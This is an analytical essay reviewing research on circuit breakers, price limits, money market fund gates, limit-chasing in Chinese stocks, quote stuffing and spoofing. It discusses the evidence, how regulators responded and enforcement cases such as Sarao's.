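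Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found that both the index and individual stocks accelerated towards their thresholds. A small group of stocks reached their upper daily price limit while the market was collapsing, and these stocks were drawn more strongly to that limit when a market-wide halt was more likely. By one measure, the pull was six times as strong once the index was within 3 points of the threshold. Fear of missing a chance to trade explains this rush to buy more easily than bad news about the economy does, though the sample is small.

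Other researchers reached different conclusions about the same week. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes a study of order records by Wang, Xu and Zhang (2019), who found that the breaker did not reduce selling pressure and worsened the imbalance between buy and sell orders in individual stocks. The survey also lists a study by Hao (2016), who compared changes over time and found no magnet effect. The magnet effect probably made the falls faster, but it is much less clear how much of their size it explains.

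### Evidence for and against a magnet

Sifat and Mohamad list 33 empirical studies, 21 of which found a magnet effect. The positive results are mostly about stocks. Only two of the five studies of futures found the effect, possibly because someone stuck in one futures contract can often trade a close substitute. In China, the most studied country, four studies found the effect and five did not. Many of the older studies used only closing prices, which cannot show how traders behaved in the minutes before a halt.

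A few researchers have found the opposite of a magnet effect. Arak and Cook (1997) studied US Treasury bond futures on mornings after a large overnight change and found a mild tendency for prices to move away from the limit. Brogaard and Roshak (2016) examined the 2,000 largest US stocks before and after regulators introduced trading barriers in 2010, using stocks without barriers as a comparison. They found that well-informed traders held back near a barrier to avoid triggering it. This restraint can slow price changes, but it also leaves fewer people to trade with, which Subrahmanyam (1997) had warned about.

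Buyers withdrew, for example, on 27 October 1997, the only day before 2020 when the US market-wide breaker stopped trading. The Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which halted the market for half an hour. It reached the next threshold, a 550-point fall, 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed early. According to Sifat and Mohamad, Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that traders cancelled unusually many buy orders in the nine minutes before the price neared a threshold. In the invented example of the seven funds, such cancellations would make each sale lower the index by more.

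#### The 2020 price-limit reform in China

*Effectiveness of price limits* (Qi, 2023) is the clearest recent study against the magnet effect. On 24 August 2020, ChiNext, a Chinese market for young companies, widened its daily price limit from 10% to 20%. Qi compared the six months before the change with the six months after, leaving out the weeks around it. If the old limit had attracted prices, few stocks should have stopped just short of it, between 9% and 9.99%. But 20% of the days with large rises fell in that range before the change, compared with 7% afterwards. For large falls, the figures were 17% and 5%. Qi concluded that there was no magnet effect.

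That conclusion may depend on how the exchange rounds prices. If a share closed at 12.34 yuan, the exact 10% limit the next day would be 13.574, which rounds to 13.57, a rise of 9.97%. A stock that had reached its limit would then be counted as stopping just short of it. Counting all moves of 9% or more together avoids this problem. These moves made up 34% of the days with large rises before the reform and 27% after it. Among days with large falls, they went from 27% to 13%. A larger proportion of big moves therefore reached at least 9% under the tighter limit, which is consistent with a magnet effect. But the early months of the pandemic could also explain the difference, so the evidence from the reform is inconclusive.

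Qi's other results show why an investor might want to sell before a limit binds. When a stock closed at its lower limit under the old rule, trading that day fell to about 69% of normal volume. After the reform, volume was about twice normal when a stock fell by more than 10%, so many would-be sellers had evidently been stuck under the old rule. Investors who sold before the limit avoided a further fall the next day, which averaged 3.4% after allowing for the market's movement, compared with 0.7% under the new rule.

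#### March 2020

The US circuit breaker was triggered again at the start of the pandemic, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. All four halts came at the 7% threshold, and the index never went on to 13%, so there was no repeat of what had happened in China. Chen told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold and that the market would probably have coped without the halts. His view is an argument against halting trading on those days, but it does not show that the threshold attracted prices.

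In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied nine halts in six countries that month. Prices accelerated before the halts and traders began to behave more alike, which fits a magnet effect. But in most cases trading volume fell and the market became more stable as the halt approached, whereas Chen's model predicts a rise in both volume and volatility. The acceleration may have come partly from buyers stepping back, or from the pandemic news itself, rather than from a rush to sell.

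#### What market data can identify

Nearly all of these studies are limited because nobody can observe the same market on the same day without its threshold. Prices come close to a halt because something has gone wrong, and a market in trouble tends to be volatile anyway. Trading records of a price accelerating and buyers cancelling their orders are therefore not enough to establish that the threshold was the reason.

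Some comparisons come closer to separating the effect of a halt from the effect of bad news. An experimenter can run the same market with and without a halt, as Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001) did in simulated markets, where traders hurried their orders as a halt approached. Their result supports the mechanism but can't show how large the effect is in a real market. Researchers can also look for patterns that bad news would not produce, such as the one Wong and colleagues found in rising stocks. In the US, a 7% fall in the index does not halt trading after 3:25 p.m., so if the threshold itself attracts prices, the pull should disappear then. However, the index has rarely come close enough to a 7% fall to test this.

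### Money market funds and redemption gates

Bank depositors may also rush to withdraw their money before they lose access to it. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a downward spiral in share prices to a bank run, where each person's withdrawal gives others a reason to withdraw. In US money market funds, the buffer itself gave investors a reason to run. These funds hold short-term debt, and many investors treat their shares as cash.

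After a run on money market funds in 2008, the SEC allowed some of them to block withdrawals for up to ten business days (a "gate") or charge a fee on withdrawals. A fund could do this once its weekly liquid assets, which it could turn into cash within a week, fell below 30% of its total assets. Funds had to publish this percentage, so investors could see how close a fund was to the threshold for a gate.

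The feedback is more direct in a fund than in the stock market, because paying out cash immediately lowers the share of the fund's assets that are liquid. Take a fund with $100 million of assets, of which $36 million are liquid. If it pays withdrawals from its liquid assets, that share falls to 30% after only about $8.6 million of withdrawals, leaving $27.4 million of liquid assets out of $91.4 million. A manager who wants to stay above the threshold has to sell other assets instead, perhaps at a loss, so part of the cash the fund holds for an emergency is hard to use in one.

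Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021) studied the run on these funds in March 2020 and found that investors left faster if a fund was near the level at which it could impose a gate. This is better evidence than a single falling index, because all the funds faced the same crisis but differed in their distance from the threshold. Part of the difference in withdrawals may still reflect the fact that a fund with little cash is a riskier place to keep money, whether or not it has a gate.

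In 2023 the SEC abolished the gates and removed the link between a fund's liquid assets and its fees. It also raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%. In effect, it replaced a triggered buffer with a larger stock of liquid assets that funds hold on ordinary days. Investors no longer have a reason to withdraw early to avoid a gate, but the funds earn less because more liquid assets usually pay lower interest.

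### Changing the trigger

Stock exchanges cannot copy this directly because they hold no cash to pay sellers. Most proposals keep the halt and change what triggers it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) models a halt triggered by a set level of volatility instead of a set price. In the model, this reduced the rise in volatility before a halt but did not remove it. Chen would also like regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading. Madhavan (1992) proposed tying the trigger to trading volume and to the gap between the best prices to buy and sell, and replacing the halt with periodic auctions so that people could still trade.

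These signals distinguish a broken market from one absorbing bad news better than price does, so a steady fall in response to real information need not stop trading. But real news can also raise volatility, and traders can learn to watch a volatility threshold just as they watch a price. Some of the proposed signals are also easier to distort than the level of a whole index. For example, anyone who can place and cancel orders in a thinly traded stock can change the gap between its best bid and ask prices.

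Another proposal is to make halts harder to predict. According to Sifat and Mohamad, Subrahmanyam argued in 1995 that halts called at an official's discretion should work better than halts fixed by rule, and in 1997 that regulators should add some randomness. If traders don't know the exact threshold, they can't all time their sales to it. Some exchanges already work partly this way; the Australian exchange, for example, has no automatic price limit but can halt trading when it sees fit.

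Making halts unpredictable creates uncertainty for everyone, including investors who aren't trying to outguess the exchange. Lok (2016), in *China's Circuit Breaker*, drew the opposite lesson from China, asking exchanges to explain openly how their breakers work and to use similar rules so that investors know what to expect. Hiding the threshold may also spread early selling over a wider range instead of preventing it. If the halt could come anywhere between a 6% and an 8% fall, a cautious fund that likes to stay 2 points away will start selling at 4%, whereas with a known threshold of 7% it could wait until 5%. Officials who can decide when to halt trading may also act late or favour those who complain loudest.

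The simplest remedy for early selling is to widen the thresholds so that ordinary price movements don't come near them. Chen recommends this for markets that are already volatile. US regulators widened theirs considerably after October 1997, and the circuit breaker did not trigger again until 2020, not even during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A threshold wide enough to avoid causing early selling may therefore be too wide to stop a sudden crash.

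The pause that did help that afternoon lasted five seconds. Hardly anybody rushes to sell to avoid a five-second wait, so shortening a halt removes most of the reason to trade ahead of it. In the calculation with the 100 lots, the $4 cost of getting stuck would shrink to almost nothing. But people can't read the news or raise cash in five seconds. A pause that short can break a chain of automatic orders, but it does little for investors who have changed their minds about what their shares are worth.

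## Pushing prices to a limit for profit

Investors who sell early to avoid a halt usually don't want the halt to happen, but someone who owns a lot of a rising Chinese stock may want it to reach its upper price limit. If the stock closes at that limit, new buyers often arrive the next morning and pay more, so an investor can profit by helping to push the price there.

### How the trade works

An ordinary stock on the main Shanghai and Shenzhen markets can rise at most 10% above the previous day's close. Trading continues at the limit, but nobody may pay more, and unfilled orders lapse at the end of the day. Suppose a stock closed at 10 yuan yesterday and today's news makes it worth 10.80. A large investor buys every share on offer up to 11 yuan, and the stock closes at the limit. To everyone else, it looks like a stock whose news justified a 15% rise that the limit prevented. Some of them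 expect a further rise, and the next morning they buy the large investor's shares for 11.27 yuan each, although the shares are worth only 10.80.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), a different group from the one that wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, set out this logic in *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*. Unlike the victims of a classic pump-and-dump scheme, who buy because a price is rising, the late buyers here reason sensibly about what the limit hides. Their only mistake is to forget that somebody may have wanted the stock to reach the limit. The speculators don't need a secret agreement, because several of them can independently see that a stock is up 8% by early afternoon and start buying it.

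How much buyers overpay depends on how often speculators push stocks to the limit. Suppose each stock previously closed at 10 yuan and can rise to at most 11, and that news strong enough to carry a stock to the limit unaided is worth 13% on average. A buyer who thinks every limit close reflects such news will pay up to 11.30 yuan. If speculators pushed half of the stocks to the limit from a gain of 8%, the average value is only 11.05 yuan. If they pushed more than 60% of them, the average falls below 11 yuan, and a buyer who knew this would not pay even the limit price. The trade should therefore become less common as buyers learn, unless inexperienced ones keep arriving.

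Publicity helps attract buyers to stocks that have hit their price limits. Seasholes and Wu (2007), in *Predictable behavior, profits, and attention*, report that Chinese television programmes discussed the stocks that had hit their limits that day. When investors in Ningbo bought such a stock the next day, about 66% of the purchases were the investor's first of that stock, against 48% for purchases in general. Peng, Rao and Wang (2016), in *Do Top 10 Lists of Daily Stock Returns Attract Investor Attention?*, compared Shanghai stocks that had all reached the limit. Those on the published list of the day's ten biggest risers attracted more attention and earned higher returns than those left off it.

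Under a second Chinese rule, which *EvoMarket* (2026) includes in its simulation of the country's market, investors cannot sell a share until the trading day after they buy it. The large investor therefore has to take the risk of holding the shares overnight. But nobody else who bought that day can sell before the close either, which makes it easier to keep the price at the limit.

### Who bought and who sold in Shenzhen

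Chen, Gao and colleagues studied trading records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange for 2012 to 2015, when stocks closed at the 10% upper limit 21,005 times. They put institutions in one group and divided individual investors into five others by the average value of their shares in the previous year. Investors in the top group each held more than 10 million yuan in shares, roughly $1.6 million at the time. On an average day, only 44 of the about 4,000 accounts trading a given stock belonged to this group, but they did 14% of the trading.

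On the day of a limit close, the large investors together bought a net 0.69% of the company's tradable shares. The next day they sold 0.51%, about three-quarters of what they had bought. By the paper's count, 83.6% of the large accounts bought on the first day and sold on the second, compared with 52.3% of institutions and under 20% of the next-largest group of individual investors. Investors with less than 5 million yuan, as groups, sold on the limit day and bought the day after.

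The price figures cover both Chinese exchanges and measure each stock against others of similar size and valuation. The table compares stocks that closed at the limit with stocks that just missed it, adding up the paper's figures for some of the days.

| Period after the close | Closed at the 10% limit | Closed up 9% to just under 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight, to the next opening price | +2.44% | −0.51% |
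| Rest of the next day | −0.30% | +0.10% |
| Day 2 | +0.45% | −0.29% |
| Days 3 to 5 | −0.05% | −0.28% |
| Days 6 to 20 | −1.46% | −1.26% |
| Days 21 to 120 | −2.28% | −1.47% |

The large investor wants to profit from the overnight jump. The jump appears only at the limit, although a 9.5% rise is nearly as good news as a 10% rise. Someone who bought at the next morning's opening price and held for 120 days did about 3.6% worse than someone who owned similar stocks.

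But a trader could not have earned the full 2.44% on every limit close. The stocks that open highest the next morning are often the ones that few people would sell at the limit, so a buyer waiting in the queue gets fewer shares of those stocks and more of the others.

Chen, Gao and colleagues interpret the later fall as a sign that speculators had pushed the price too high. But the second column of the table shows that stocks that had just missed the limit fell by 3.0% from day 3 onwards, compared with about 3.8% for stocks that had closed at it. Most of the decline therefore seems to follow any very large rise, which weakens their interpretation. The researchers would answer that some of the near misses were failed attempts to reach the limit.

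Their better evidence links the fall to the buyers. On ordinary days, the stocks that large investors bought went on to do well. After a limit close, heavier buying by large investors predicted worse returns. The paper puts this effect at 2.27% over 120 days for an average-sized purchase, but that is relative to what the same purchase would predict on an ordinary day. Compared with a limit close in which large investors bought nothing, the same coefficients imply a fall of about 1.3%.

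Nothing similar happened at the lower limit, where large investors sold on both days. Short selling (selling borrowed shares to buy them back later more cheaply) was difficult and expensive in China, so few people could profit by pushing a price down. *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) argues that pushing by large investors causes the magnet effect, but such pushing can explain at most the pull of upper limits.

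### The move from a 10% to a 5% limit

Large investors might buy any stock that has risen sharply, whether or not it has hit a price limit, and sell it to people who chase rising prices. To test this, Chen, Gao and colleagues studied 119 Shenzhen companies whose limit changed. Chinese exchanges give a company "special treatment" (ST) status if it has lost money two years running or its net assets are very low. At the time, this status cut the daily price limit on its shares from 10% to 5%.

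Investors know by the end of January that a company has made a second annual loss, but the exchange assigns the status only in March or April. This delay is useful because investors learn nothing new about the company when the limit tightens. The researchers looked at the 60 days before the change and the 60 days after it. They compared the earlier days when a stock rose more than 5% with the later days when it hit its new 5% limit.

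Before the change, large investors bought 0.11% of the tradable shares on such a day and a little more the next day. After it, they bought 0.15% and then sold 0.05% the next day. The later fall in price became steeper, and was steepest after days when large investors had bought the most. Rises of more than 4% also became more common, although a tighter limit is meant to restrain large movements.

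Large investors' switch from buying to selling on the second day is good evidence that the limit influenced them. A preference for rising stocks does not explain the switch as well, because the same companies had also risen sharply before the change. Still, large investors sold only a third of what they had bought, a much weaker pattern than in ordinary stocks.

The price results need more caution. After the change, the next day's opening price was 1.6 percentage points higher relative to the earlier period, but a tighter limit would produce that even without speculators. If news justifies an 8% rise, a 10% limit lets the whole rise happen today, while a 5% limit leaves 3 points for tomorrow. The extra fall between days 11 and 120 was 17.4 percentage points, several times the extra rise that preceded it, so it can't just be the reversal of one day's push. Something else about these troubled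 companies in the months after they received ST status probably contributed. The study had too few companies leaving ST status to check whether the pattern disappeared when the limit widened again.

### Pushing the price or predicting the buyers

The Shenzhen study counts each group's purchases by the day, so it does not show whether large investors bought before or after the stock reached its limit. Only orders placed before then could have pushed it there. Chen, Gao and colleagues say they did not aim to identify manipulators and that their data cannot separate the effects of naive buyers, publicity and coordination among speculators.

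Seasholes and Wu studied Shanghai stocks between January 2001 and July 2003, using data that included the time of each order. A Chinese newspaper had described a group of traders in Ningbo who specialised in stocks at their upper limit, and the researchers found ten accounts that followed this strategy strictly. These accounts placed less than 5% of the day's orders before the stock hit its limit, 58% in the five minutes after it did, and 85% within the hour. Most of these orders therefore came too late to have pushed the price to the limit.

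The researchers then widened the group to 7,878 accounts that had made the same overnight trade at least five times and committed at least 100,000 yuan to it. These traders earned an average of 1.16% overnight, or 0.71% after costs, which is 7,100 yuan on a stake of a million. They lost money on about a quarter of the days. Because the group includes only repeat traders, the average leaves out people who tried the trade a few times, lost money and gave up. The Shenzhen study avoids this problem because it sorts investors by their wealth in the previous year.

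Individual investors took the other side of the trades in Shanghai too. Those who sold on the limit day missed a further rise of 1.46%, and those who bought the next day lost 0.88% over the following five days. The professionals seemed to anticipate when individuals would buy. They put an average of 9.1 million yuan into each stock when five or fewer hit their limits on the same day, which drew a good deal of attention to each one, but only 0.8 million when more than 100 did. The more they invested in a stock, the more of it individuals bought the next day.

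Large investors' skill at prediction could also explain much of the Shenzhen evidence. If they pick the stocks that will attract the most late buyers, those stocks will rise too far and then fall furthest, even if the investors' own orders barely move the price. Part of the overnight rise may happen without speculators. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) shows mathematically that demand left unfilled at the limit can carry a rise into the next day, even if the news on the two days is unrelated.

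Traders who push a price to its limit are also hard to tell apart from traders who predict it will get there. A huge order to buy at the limit price cannot raise the price, but it can absorb all the shares on offer and so keep the stock at its limit until the close. The Ningbo traders' orders may have had this effect whether or not the traders intended it. Records of large investors' orders in the minutes before a stock first touches its limit would show who pushed it there. Intent would still be hard to prove, because an investor who thinks a stock is cheap may place the same orders.

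### Enforcement and rule changes in China

Chen, Gao and colleagues mention that the strategy appears in some enforcement cases, but they name none. A closely related case appears in *“投资者保护·明规则、识风险”案例* (2017), a warning to investors from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). A trader surnamed Ren bought 450,000 shares at a discount on 23 November 2011. In the last few minutes of trading that day, he placed four orders for a total of 63,000 more, each above the best existing bid, and lifted the price from 29.35 to 30 yuan. The next day he sold 500,000 shares. The CSRC treated this as manipulation, but the price rose only 2.21% in those minutes and Ren was not trying to reach a limit. Neither he nor any trader in the two academic studies set off a trading halt on purpose.

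The Shanghai Stock Exchange targets the practice more directly in its monitoring rules for the STAR Market, a board for technology companies. The rules (*上海证券交易所科创板股票异常交易实时监控细则*) list keeping a stock at its limit price as a type of abnormal trading, alongside false orders and pushing prices up or down. They allow the exchange to discipline investors and require it to report suspected manipulation to the CSRC.

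The Shanghai Stock Exchange's investor guide, *异常交易监控（二）*, gives numerical criteria for pushing the closing price. The investor must trade at least 300,000 shares or 3 million yuan's worth in the closing auction and account for at least 30% of the volume, and the price must move by 3% or more. Ren's orders and the price rise they caused would both have been too small to meet these criteria. Traders can see from the published figures how far they can go, as they can from a circuit breaker's threshold, although the exchange also considers the company's news and the state of the market.

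Penalties for manipulation in general have become heavier and the standards for proving it more precise, according to *操纵证券市场行为的行政监管实务解析（上）* (何, 高 and colleagues, 2026), a review by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. That may have made the limit trade riskier, but it is unclear how common the trade still is. Recent research on wider limits has looked at other effects. For example, *Price Limits and Financial Reporting Quality* (Zhang, Ye and Liu, 2026) found that financial reporting by ChiNext companies improved after the market widened its limits.

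On 6 July 2026 the exchanges doubled the daily limit for ST stocks from 5% to 10%, according to Caixin's *China Overhauls Stock Trading Rules to Boost Efficiency, Curb Speculation* (2026). This reverses the change that Chen, Gao and colleagues studied, and it applies to all ST companies on the same day, whatever their finances. It offers a chance to test whether the tighter limit caused the trade. If it did, large investors should now be less likely to buy an ST stock on a day when it rises 5% and sell it the next day, though they may start doing so at 10%.

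## Quote stuffing and spoofing

Quote stuffing and spoofing rely on orders that the trader means to cancel, whereas a large investor who pushes a Chinese stock to its limit has to buy the shares and hold them overnight. In quote stuffing, a trader sends and cancels orders so fast that other computers fall behind and work from old prices. In spoofing, the orders mislead others about how much buying or selling is coming. Both practices damage information that a market's safeguards also need. The limit up-limit down (LULD) mechanism acts on the best quoted prices, and during the flash crash many firms' programs stopped trading because two price feeds disagreed.

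### Nasdaq's six channels

An exchange sends out a message for every order, cancellation and trade, and traders' computers use these messages to track prices. If messages arrive faster than a system can process them, they queue, and anyone waiting for the last one sees an old price. Even a short delay can be valuable. *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality* (Gao and Mizrach, 2017) mentions that the SEC fined Citadel Securities $22.6 million in January 2017 over two algorithms that exploited differences between the public price feed and the more accurate direct feeds. That case did not concern quote stuffing, but a stuffer would be trying to create the same kind of difference.

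In 2010 Nasdaq divided its messages among six channels by the first letter of a stock's ticker symbol, with A and B in the first channel, C and D in the second, and so on. *The Externality of High Frequency Trading* (Ye, Yao and Gai, 2012) argued that a burst of messages in one stock could slow trading in other stocks in its channel, but not in stocks in the other five. A trader who wanted to delay one stock's prices could therefore flood any stock in the same channel with messages. If traders did this, message traffic for stocks in the same channel should rise and fall together more than market-wide traffic can explain.

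To test this, they counted the messages for 2,377 stocks in every minute of 55 trading days between March and June 2010. For each stock, they added up the messages of all the other stocks in its channel, removed the part of that total that market-wide traffic could explain, and checked whether the remainder predicted the stock's own messages. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with the channels the stock did not belong to. They found an abnormally strong link within channels. They also ran a discontinuity test, which looks for a sudden change at the boundary between channels, where neighbours in the alphabet are handled separately. Alphabetical grouping makes this a good test because companies whose symbols begin with A or B have no business reason to attract orders in the same minute on that account.

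In the blog post *Know Thy Model*, David objected that the regression finds quote stuffing where there is none. He ran it on invented message counts and found no channel effect when all stocks were equally busy on average. When he made some stocks much busier than others and changed which ones from day to day, he got channel effects about as large as the paper's. He also pointed out that the researchers had counted trades and the orders that led to them, although a stuffer's orders are meant to be cancelled.

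His simulation also has a weakness. As he describes it, a random draw each day decides how many of a channel's stocks are busy, so activity in stocks on the same channel rises and falls together in his data. Real stocks with similar symbols have no obvious reason to move together. Still, he is right that the regression detects shared movement regardless of its cause, so it cannot establish that anyone flooded a channel for profit. His simulation did not cover the discontinuity test.

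The argument about separation depends only on the queues, regardless of who fills them. Suppose Nasdaq's system could handle 600,000 messages a second and normally received 300,000 (both figures are invented). With a single queue, it would take more than 300,000 extra messages a second to cause a delay, which would affect every stock. With six equal channels, it would take just over 50,000 extra messages a second to delay one channel, but this would affect only about 400 stocks and not the other 2,000 or so.

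Separating the stocks is plainly an improvement if a faulty program causes the flood. But it also lets someone who wants to delay one particular stock do so with a sixth of the traffic, and he can use the alphabetical rule to work out which other stocks to flood. Only an attack on the whole market still needs the full 300,000. Nasdaq could have hidden the rule by reassigning stocks at random each morning, but a trader could probably have worked out the new grouping by sending short bursts and timing the delays.

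### Faulty programs and deliberate floods

Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness (2016), in *Quote Stuffing*, found bursts of orders and cancellations on every trading day of 2010. Over 74% of US exchange-listed securities had at least one burst that year. During a burst, orders were smaller and shorter-lived, trading costs and short-term volatility rose, and it became harder to trade without moving the price.

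Gao and Mizrach measured the effects of bursts of cancellations on Nasdaq between 2008 and 2016. They counted a burst when a stock had at least 500 cancellations in a minute, its very fast cancellations were at least 30 standard deviations above their recent average for that minute of the day, and Reuters carried no news about the company from the day before to the day after. They then compared the minute after a burst with the same minute on the previous day. The median gap between the best prices to buy and sell widened from 0.20% to 0.23% of the price. The effect was larger in the most volatile cases. At the 90th percentile, the range over which the best bid moved within the minute grew from 0.43% to 1.11%. The bursts did not necessarily cause all of this, because something else may have disturbed both the price and the programs quoting it.

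The public price feed slowed down as well. In 2015 and 2016, about 80,000 extra messages across Nasdaq were associated with a one-millisecond delay, but only 268 fast cancellations in a particular stock produced the same delay for that stock. Gao and Mizrach also found that the fastest firms did a larger share of the trading during bursts. This would fit with their profiting from the delay, though they may simply be better at trading through a disturbance caused by someone else's faulty program.

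Stucchio, who has written trading software, argues in *Quote stuffing is a software bug* that nearly all bursts are accidents of this kind. He describes a program that places an order when some measure of the market rises above a threshold and cancels it when the measure falls below. The program works well almost all the time, but when the measure hovers around the threshold, the program places and cancels the same order repeatedly. Two programs can also trigger each other, which a firm can't discover by testing its own program on past data. In 2011, two sellers' programs on Amazon kept repricing a book in response to each other until it was listed at $23 million. Egginton and colleagues accept that algorithms "chasing" each other may explain some of the bursts they counted.

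Stucchio also argues that deliberate stuffing would lose money. An exchange normally fills orders at the same price in the order they arrived, so a trader who keeps cancelling and replacing an order goes to the back of the queue each time. The orders ahead of his fill the small sales by ordinary investors, but a well-informed investor selling a large number of shares will reach his order too, and the price is then likely to fall. This is a good argument about orders at the best price, but a stuffer does not need to trade at all and can send his orders at prices where hardly anyone will fill them.

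He also argues that a few thousand orders a second are too few to slow modern computers. Gao and Mizrach's figure of 268 cancellations counts against this, at least for the public feed. A rival firm with its own direct feed may cope much better.

It is hard to tell from message records alone whether a burst of orders was deliberate, because a planned burst can look identical to an accidental one. *Ultra-Fast Activity and Intraday Market Quality* (2018) uses the same measure, very brief orders between the best bid and offer, for both spoofing and honest competition among firms that quote prices. A record of who sent the orders and what else that firm was trading would be better evidence. If one firm's bursts repeatedly came just before it made profitable trades in the delayed stocks, a software fault would be an unlikely explanation, particularly as firms have good reason to fix faults that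 cost them money. Some bursts are surely accidents, and nobody has shown what share of the rest are deliberate.

### Spoofing and the Sarao case

Spoofing depends on other traders believing that the orders they see are genuine. *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?* (Brogaard, Li and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which the best bid for a stock is $99 and the best offer is $100. A trader who wants to buy more cheaply places a genuine order to buy at $98.75, then a much larger order to sell at a little under $100. Other traders take the large order as a sign of heavy selling and lower their prices, someone sells to him at $98.75, and he cancels the large order. He risks somebody buying from him before he can cancel. If spoofing became common enough, traders would stop believing in large orders, and they would learn less about supply and demand from honest investors'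 orders too.

The best-known spoofing case is that of Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader whom US prosecutors charged in 2015. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he pleaded guilty the next year to one count each of wire fraud and spoofing. He admitted using an automated program in his scheme from at least January 2009 until at least April 2014. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) adds that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including the day of the flash crash.

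His admission does not settle how much he contributed to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it. *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* reports that they attributed it to market conditions that day combined with the disruptive way a large sell order entered the market. This broadly supports the regulators' original account, which did not mention spoofing. Fortune (2016) reported that by the time of the guilty plea, the authorities were saying Sarao's orders had added to volatility, which other firms' automatic responses then made worse.

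Both views could be correct. Sarao used his program on many days when the market did not crash, so his orders alone were not enough to cause one. But they may have led a few more buyers to leave on an afternoon when others were already leaving. We can't know what would have happened without him, and a defendant who is settling a case has reasons to accept the government's account. The safest conclusion is that he made the imbalance worse by an unknown amount.

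### What litigation releases reveal

Brogaard and colleagues tried to measure the harm from spoofing in general. Their records covered 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011 and gave each trader a code, so they could match a suspicious order with the same trader's orders in the opposite direction. They required six things of a spoofing order:

- The trader eventually cancelled it.
- It improved on the best existing price.
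- It came within a second of an order in the opposite direction.
- It was larger than that order.
- The trader cancelled it within a second of the opposite order's execution or cancellation.
- The trader did not trade in the false order's direction during the same second.

The average stock had 128 such orders a day. About five of them succeeded, meaning that the genuine order was filled. The activity was concentrated in certain stocks and periods, so on a typical day a stock had none that succeeded.

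Spoofers choose when and where to act, so simply comparing days with more and less spoofing would be misleading. The researchers therefore used 12 SEC litigation releases announcing court cases about price manipulation. About 46% of the companies also had shares listed in the United States, where the SEC could pursue manipulators. In the five days after a release, spoofing in these stocks fell by 0.19 standard deviations relative to stocks listed only in Canada, or roughly 2.4 fewer successful spoofing orders per stock per day.

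Brogaard and colleagues used the market's response to these falls to estimate that one standard deviation more spoofing raises the effective spread, a measure of what traders pay to trade, by about 65%. It also raises minute-by-minute volatility by 12%. They found no clear effect on five-minute volatility or on the gap between the best quoted prices.

The direction of these results is believable, but the size is surprising. If the figures are right, 2.4 fewer successful spoofing orders a day reduced trading costs by about 12%, although such orders made up only 0.002% of the volume of all orders. The strict definition may have missed a good deal of spoofing. The releases could also have discouraged other kinds of manipulation, in which case the estimated effect of spoofing would include theirs. One of the releases described in the study concerned four people accused of inflating the share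 prices of two tiny companies, which has little to do with fast false orders.

The comparison with stocks listed only in Canada could also overstate the overall fall in spoofing, because some spoofers may have moved to those stocks after a release. A change over five days is evidence that traders noticed the announcement, but not that they had given up spoofing.

The researchers also looked at the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform that first banned spoofing by name. After the Senate passed the bill on 20 May, spoofing in the cross-listed stocks fell by 1.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the data began only on 3 May, so the period before the vote lasted less than three weeks and included the flash crash. Trading in the cross-listed stocks may simply have been returning to normal after an unusually volatile two weeks. Spoofing did not noticeably change when the bill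 became law in July.

### Caps, fees and punishment

Message limits can deal with quote stuffing without proof of intent. Stucchio describes two that were in use when he was writing. One caps the number of messages a trader may send in a set period. Under the other, a broker or exchange may penalise or disconnect a trader whose orders lead to too few trades. A post on Finextra, a financial technology website, also mentions exchange rules that cap transactions per second.

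An order-to-trade limit measured over a day restrains firms that cancel heavily all day, but it does little to prevent a short flood of orders. If a firm makes 10,000 trades a day and may send 100 orders for each trade, it can send a million orders a day, so a burst of 20,000 in one second uses only 2% of its allowance. A cap on orders per second stops such a burst, at least until several firms or accounts send orders at once. It also stops a flood caused by a faulty program, so it is one of the few safeguards discussed here that suit both accidents and attacks.

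A fee on every cancelled order is harder to set. Firms that quote prices must keep updating them, and Gao and Mizrach cite an SEC estimate of about 20 cancellations for each trade in Nasdaq stocks in 2013. At a tenth of a cent per cancellation, a burst of 20,000 would cost $20, which is unlikely to deter anyone who expects to gain more than that. At 10 cents, the burst would cost $2,000, but an honest firm would pay $2 in fees for each trade. If it earns a cent a share on trades of 100 shares, it makes only $1 per trade, so the fee would drive it out of the market or force it to quote worse prices. Charging only for cancellations above a generous allowance avoids much of this problem, though traders will then learn to stay just below it.

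The record doesn't show which of these measures worked. Gao and Mizrach counted 673 bursts a day in 2008, 917 in 2011, and about 200 between 2013 and 2016. Message limits may have contributed to the decline, but high-frequency trading as a whole was also shrinking at the time. Criminal prosecution can't have started the decline, because the first federal indictment for spoofing came in October 2014.

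Punishing spoofers requires evidence of intent, which requires better surveillance. Sarao kept spoofing for almost four years after Dodd-Frank, even though the exchange's computers recorded his orders. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, he later showed investigators how to recognise manipulation, and the government reprogrammed its detection software using what he told them. More than a dozen people had since faced spoofing charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that, largely because of this help, he received only a year of home detention on top of the four months he had already spent in jail.

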